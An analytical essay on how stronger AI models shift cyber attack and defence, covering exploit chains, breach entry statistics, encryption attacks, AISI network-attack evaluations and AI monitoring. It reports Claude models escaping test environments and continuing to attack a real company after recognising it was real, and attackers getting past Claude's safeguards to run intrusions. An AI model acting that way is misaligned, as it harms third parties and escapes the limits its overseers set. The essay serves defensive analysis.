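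*Apple Unveils iPhone Memory Protections to Combat Sophisticated Attacks* (Kovacs, 2025) reports that the protection is always on and covers the kernel and more than 70 other processes. Apple says its researchers tried and failed to rebuild several real exploit chains against it, even after substituting new flaws. That is encouraging, though the claim comes from Apple itself. *Will Macs get Apple's new memory protection?* (The Eclectic Light Company, 2025) notes that GrapheneOS, a hardened version of Android, already had a similar protection, and that Apple's does not stop every kind of attack. DarkSword does not show whether the protection works, because it targets iOS 18, which the iPhone 17 has never run.

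Skilled attackers also look for ways around a barrier. FORCEDENTRY's developers escaped the sandbox without a second memory error, by misusing features that worked as designed. DarkSword's developers wrote the whole attack in JavaScript, so they did not have to defeat the iPhone's protections against unapproved machine code. When Mozilla froze prototypes in Firefox, it closed one route out of the browser's sandbox but left others open.

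### A small edge in skill, or a high price

These chains are weaker evidence for the power of a small edge than they seem. The teams that built them may not have been better at finding flaws than Apple's or Google's researchers, since an attacker needs only one complete chain. The flaws in the four iPhone chains also date from before defenders searched with models like Mythos Preview. Those chains show that experts could find flaws that fuzzers, code review and early AI tools had missed, but not that the same experts could still find enough flaws for a chain after a search with a strong model. The later Chrome zero-days suggest that some attackers still can, although nobody outside Google knows whether its searches had covered those flaws.

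The evidence that defence has made attacks rare and costly, at least for people who install updates, is better than the evidence that it has made them short-lived. An attacking team has to find several flaws that work together, and Apple keeps fixing some of those flaws. But FORCEDENTRY lasted at least seven months, Triangulation's operators may have been active for four years, and other attacks may have gone undetected.

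Whether large-scale repair breaks an attacker's chain depends on how many spare flaws the attacker has. Suppose a chain needs one flaw at each of five layers, the attacker knows k usable flaws at each layer, and the defender repairs each of them with probability r, independently. The attacker keeps at least one complete chain with probability

(1 − r^k)^5.

| Flaws the attacker knows at each layer | Defender repairs 50% | Defender repairs 90% |
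|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 12% |
| 30 | Almost 100% | 81% |

A small human team with one flaw at each layer is near the top of the table, where almost any serious search by the defender will stop the attack. A stronger AI model could move an attacker towards the bottom. The price of a chain of phone exploits mostly reflects scarce expert labour, and OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, one such layer, produced working exploits at $1,279 each. Nobody has published a comparable search of a phone or a browser's sandbox, where the cost may be far higher.

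By the same formula, hardening one layer can reduce the attacker's chance of success more than further repairs at every layer. With 30 known flaws at each layer and 90% of them repaired, the attacker still has a working chain 81% of the time. If a protection such as Apple's leaves only one of the 30 flaws usable at a single layer, the figure falls to about 8%, unless the attacker finds a route around that layer.

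## Break-ins that do not depend on a flaw in the source code

An attacker who wants a company's files seldom needs an exploit chain like the ones that broke into iPhones. The attacker can log in with an employee's password, and a convincing phone call may be enough to get one. Using a better model to search source code doesn't prevent the password theft or the login. The value of a stronger AI's advantage in finding flaws therefore depends partly on how many break-ins begin with a flaw.

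### How break-ins begin

Two annual studies found that just under a third of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), a summary of the telecoms company's latest breach report, gives 31%. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which covers more than 500,000 hours of investigations by its incident-response firm Mandiant, gives 32%.

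The table adds other ways of breaking in. Verizon's figure for stolen credentials (passwords and other login details) comes from Underhill (2026), in *2026 Verizon DBIR*. Mandiant's phishing figures come from Google's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), and the figures for cloud services come from SecurityWeek. A dash means there is no comparable figure, not that the share is zero.

| First step | Verizon | Mandiant | Mandiant, cloud cases |
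|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | – | 16% |
| Deception by phone | – | 11% | 23% |
| Deception by email | – | 6% | 15% |
| Compromised third party | – | – | 17% |
| Insider | – | – | 14% |

Verizon's and Mandiant's totals for exploits are nearly equal, but the two studies cover different break-ins. Verizon combines its own data with data from incident-response firms, law enforcement and industry, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports a sample of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Mandiant counts its own investigations. Its percentages cover only cases where it could identify the attackers' first step, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Exploits have led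 Mandiant's list for six years. In Verizon's data, they rose from 20% to 31% in one year and overtook stolen credentials for the first time in 19 years.

The reports also use different categories. Verizon's 13% includes only breaches that began with stolen credentials. According to Passwork, attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of the breaches. BriefGlance's *Vulnerability Exploitation Overtakes Stolen Credentials as Top Breach Entry Point* reports that outside suppliers played a part in 48%, but a flaw in a supplier's product could count both there and as an exploit. Mandiant has a separate category for attackers who take over access from another group, which doesn't show how the first group got in. longform.social puts this category at roughly 10% to 13%. Misconfiguration is especially hard to count because if an attacker finds a password in a folder left open to the internet,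 an investigator might record the cause as stolen credentials.

Even the 31% overstates the share of break-ins that a better search of source code could prevent. Mintz's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the flaws used in these break-ins as known vulnerabilities. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers blame the rise more on organisations falling behind with repairs than on AI. The share of break-ins that needed a flaw unknown to the defender must therefore be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

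Both studies cover 2025, before Mythos Preview. They show which routes were easiest for attackers then, and cheaper exploits could change that.

### Three break-ins and what would have stopped them

In March 2026 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned that Russian intelligence services were phishing users of messaging apps. NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts* (2026), a bulletin for credit union regulators, lists officials, military personnel, political figures and journalists among the targets. Someone who logs in with an account owner's details can read what the owner can read even if the app has no flaws, so scanning its source code would not have helped. Requiring something that a victim cannot type into a fake page, such as a physical security key, can stop many attacks of this kind.

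FIR Risk's *The Responder's Report* describes a phone-call campaign in the first half of 2025 by a group that Google's analysts call UNC6040. Callers persuaded employees to hand over credentials or to authorise the attackers' own versions of legitimate business applications. Victims received extortion notes long after the theft. Their software had worked as designed, because an authorised user had approved the connection. Scanning the source code would have found nothing to repair, but a rule that only administrators may approve new applications might have blocked the second method.

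In the misconfiguration case, which Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its AI models left test environments and compromised real organisations in three incidents. The Record reports that a misunderstanding with the testing company Irregular had left the machines running Claude open to the internet. The models had been told that they had no internet access. According to GovTech, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one in the test. Over four runs it obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and it continued after recognising that the system was real.

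Trying to load a web page from the test machine would have revealed the open connection, which no search of source code would have found. Scanning the victim's code could have helped only if a flaw in it exposed the credentials. The attack also did not require the strongest model, since Opus 4.7 is weaker than Mythos Preview.

### Cathedral's route into Anthropic

In the supplier case, the security startup Cathedral tested Anthropic's systems under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers and disclosed the results on 26 October 2026. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that Cathedral's AI agents found ways in through third-party software for administration, sales, HR and IT. The agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

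Cathedral argues in its draft report that weaknesses in ordinary business software are enough to endanger the most advanced organisations. Anthropic confirms that the researchers reached a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, but says they never reached source code, model weights (a model's trained parameters) or customers' conversations. Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of overstating the national-security implications and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum.

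Anthropic also says that Cathedral attacked Anthropic's own software for several days without success before turning to the third-party tools, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which relays the Washington Post. If so, the 12 hours probably exclude those days. Anthropic's code would also have held up better than its suppliers' code, as one would expect if a company with very strong models had searched its own code well. But this account comes from Anthropic, and it is not known how much effort went into each attempt.

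Scanning Anthropic's source code would not have stopped these agents, because they exploited flaws in its suppliers' products. A scan of the suppliers' code might have stopped them, but customers usually cannot see that code. Anthropic did control how much each product could access. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the Washington Post and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though he called the problem common.

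Suppliers also played a part in an earlier breach that let outsiders use Mythos Preview while Anthropic was restricting it. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the access to a breach at Mercor, which handles data for AI companies, and that breach to another at LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting programs to AI models. The outsiders gained access to a superior model without needing one to break in. A leading AI company can therefore lose some of its lead through a supplier with weak security.

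### Software and devices that owners cannot repair

A company normally cannot search a closed product for flaws itself, though it can ask the supplier to. Attackers can still study the program as shipped, as Anthropic's models did with the Windows kernel. Systems kept out of public view also have flaws. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reports that Mythos found flaws in such systems within hours during an official test. Senator Mark Warner had said that the model "broke into" almost all the classified systems, but the official warned that finding flaws within hours did not mean exploiting them in that time.

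If the maker has abandoned a product, nobody may be left to fix its flaws. A better search for flaws then helps the attacker more than the owner, who can only disconnect the product, shield it or replace it. Owners are often in a similar position with firmware, the software built into a device, and attackers already frequently use zero-days against network equipment. Mistakes in a chip can remain after every software update, and the hidden hardware feature used in Operation Triangulation did not appear in the phone's software.

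### The mathematics of encryption

A program can carry out an encryption method perfectly and still be insecure if someone finds a shortcut in the mathematics. RSA, a widely used method, relies on a public number N that is the product of two secret primes. To sign a message, represented by a number m, the owner uses the primes to compute a signature s for which

sᵉ leaves remainder m when divided by N,

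where e is also public. Anyone can check the signature, but nobody knows a practical way to compute it for a large N without the primes.

In a toy version with N = 33 and e = 3, the signature of 2 is 29, because 29³ = 24,389 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 33. Multiplying 29 by itself gives 841, which leaves remainder 16, and 16 is the signature of 4. Someone who has seen the first signature can therefore forge the second without knowing the primes. To prevent such forgeries, signing standards put each message into a fixed format before it is signed.

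An attacker can try to forge signatures like this or find the secret key by factoring N. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, made both attacks easier for old 1,024-bit keys (about 309 decimal digits). Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that the computation needed fell 3.5-fold and that one forgery takes four billion queries.

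If each query asks the key's owner for a signature, and the owner's device produces 1,000 signatures a second, four billion queries would take about 46 days. An owner who limits or monitors such requests could stop the attack. A 3.5-fold saving also matters mainly to attackers who could almost carry out the attack without it.

Other published results are also far from practical use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a newer signature scheme, and to attack a shortened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affects systems in use. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two standards meant to withstand quantum computers. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports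 that outside cryptographers said the attack would take far more computing than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

Some discoveries are not public. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that on 2 December the NSA and two other US bodies jointly stated that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The three bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA did not name the companies or the algorithms.

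A practical private discovery in this field could be worth more to a leader than many flaws in code, because defenders would need years to respond. US agencies have until 2035 to finish moving to the new encryption standards, and some equipment keeps the same encryption for its whole life. New encryption also can't protect messages that someone has already copied, whereas a software repair stops attackers from using the flaw on the repaired machine. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later.

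### Where a stronger model helps

A stolen password works as well for a weak model as for a strong one, but the attacker may need more skill after logging in.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. With ten attempts each, chance could explain the difference in completed attacks, so the average step counts are better evidence of a gap between the models.

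Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which concerns industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the result is only weak evidence of how well it can attack the equipment. AISI's July comparison showed that open-weight models also acquire this skill after some months.

None of these networks had active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but cannot say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

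Alarms could magnify a small difference in skill, as the successive steps of an exploit do. Suppose each step has a probability q of raising an alarm that defenders act on in time. The chance of completing 32 steps unnoticed is then

(1 − q)³².

The attacker's chance of finishing is about 3% when q is 10% and about 19% when q is 5%. If the steps are independent, an attacker that is half as likely to be detected at each step is therefore nearly six times as likely to finish.

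Evidence from real break-ins suggests that stealth helps intruders, although this evidence does not compare AI models. Mandiant found that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11, and Google attributes the rise partly to better evasion. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans working in companies' IT jobs. Those workers enter as employees, so skill at breaking into networks cannot explain the whole difference.

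Long AI-run operations do not require the newest model. In November 2025, before any of the 2026 models were released, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The Express Tribune reports that the attackers got past Claude's safeguards and had it scan networks and look for weaknesses. The Chinese government denies involvement.

A better model may also help attackers deceive employees, who do not become harder to fool each time a defender upgrades the AI that searches its code. Deception by email fell from 14% to 6% of Mandiant's cases in a year, while phone calls became the second most common way for attackers to get in. BriefGlance reports that deception aimed at mobile phones succeeds 40% more often than deception by traditional email. Live conversation seems to work better than email, but it used to require a skilled caller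 for each victim. A model that converses well could call thousands of people at once.

That argument favors capable models, but not necessarily the strongest one. If last year's model can already convince an employee that it is the IT department, a somewhat better model adds little. The strongest model may matter more against wary targets, when the deception has to last for weeks and fit what the victim already knows. No figure here measures that difference. A company can also prevent employees from granting new access on their own, for example by requiring a second person to approve it.

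### AI that watches networks and accounts

Defenders can also use AI to look for signs of an intruder, however the intruder got in. Although an attacker may need only one overlooked flaw, the defender needs to notice only one step of a 32-step attack, provided someone acts before the damage is done.

The speed of attacks is one reason to automate the review of alerts. In 2022, the first intruder typically took more than eight hours to pass access to another group. In 2025, the median was 22 seconds, according to longform.social, so an intrusion that triggers a minor-looking alert can become a serious attack before a person has read the alert.

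False alarms are a harder problem in detecting intruders than in finding code flaws, because no test comparable to crashing a program can confirm that an unusual login came from an intruder and not an employee on holiday. Suppose a company records 10 million events a day, 20 of them caused by an intruder. A detector that catches 90% of the intruder's events and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest raises 18 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones each day. A model that investigates every alarm could be useful even if it is weaker than the attacker's model, because people would otherwise ignore most of the alarms.

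The incidents give mixed evidence on whether monitoring works. Anthropic says its systems flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. But it does not say how much the detection relied on AI, and the agents had already reached sensitive data. The organisations that Claude models compromised during tests had not noticed the break-ins. AISI plans to add monitoring and real-time response to its simulated networks, which would allow a direct comparison of attacking and defending models.

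Checking accounts and configurations is easier than recognising a skilled intruder. A model can list which outside applications can read a company's data, which accounts no longer have an owner and which machines can reach the internet. Each answer is easy to verify, so a defender does not need the strongest model. Such checks could have found the applications that UNC6040's victims approved and the open connection in Anthropic's tests. They would not have found the flaws in products from Anthropic's suppliers, but they could have shown how much an intruder could reach through those flaws.

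AI companies can also watch how customers use their models and block accounts that are being used to attack someone. Like the companies' limits on exploit building, this affects only their own customers.
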